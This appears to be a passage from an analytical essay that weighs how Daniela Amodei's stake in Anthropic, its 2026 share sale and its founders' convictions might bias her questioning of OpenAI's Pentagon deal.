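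The podcast launched 12 days before the public filing, but the gap means little. Investors had known about the plan since June, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) was already describing the prospectus on 2 October. The podcast's producers, rather than Anthropic, probably chose the release date. The recording date would matter more, but it is unknown, and podcasts of this kind often record interviews weeks or months ahead. If Amodei spoke to Isaacson in the spring, the sale was not yet public, though she may already have known about it. If she spoke before 27 August, she didn't know that Judge Lin would rule for Anthropic.

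She had a financial interest whatever the date. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names her on its cover as president and co-founder, and she presumably owns a large stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also lists Dario's reputation among the risks to the business. If a founder's reputation affects the business, Anthropic can benefit from a flattering comparison with OpenAI.

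But bringing up the Pentagon was unlikely to help sell shares. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that it could lose revenue and customers because of the government's actions and attitudes toward it, and the dispute was the obvious example. An executive thinking only about the share price might have changed the subject. US securities law also limits how a company may promote itself before a share sale, which gives executives another reason to be careful in interviews and might help explain why Daniela Amodei asked a question instead of making an accusation.

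The sale may matter more for Anthropic's future consistency than for its president's motives in October. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports critics' view that going public will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. Dario could ignore a few unhappy investors in February, but he now has many more investors, and some may want him to settle with the Pentagon.

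### Interest and truth

Amodei can be right about the deal even though she has a stake in Anthropic. Her stake is a good reason to be wary of anything listeners have to take on her word, such as a story about how Altman behaved when she worked for him. But her question about the deal depends very little on her word. It is based on the timing of the signing, the published contract language and Altman's own admission that he rushed, and someone with no stake in any AI company could have asked it on the same evidence.

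Amodei's stake in Anthropic matters more when considering what she chose to compare. The Pentagon dispute is the episode in which Anthropic looks best next to OpenAI. It would have looked less good in a comparison of how the two companies have treated their own safety promises, or of how early each began classified work.

Conviction may be a bigger source of bias than money. The Information's report, in the translation on 凤凰网, says that Dario has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and that people inside Anthropic joke about his obsession with Altman. One investor found him more like a religious leader than a chief executive. This suggests conviction, which can distort judgment as badly as greed does. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a similar problem in a comment quoted by Constantin, describing "a company that convinces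 itself its own dominance is the greater good". People who believe that their company has to win for the world to be safe will find it easy to think badly of its main rival, and may do so sincerely.

Altman's account of why he signed deserves the same treatment. It isn't false just because he had a strong interest in looking like a peacemaker.
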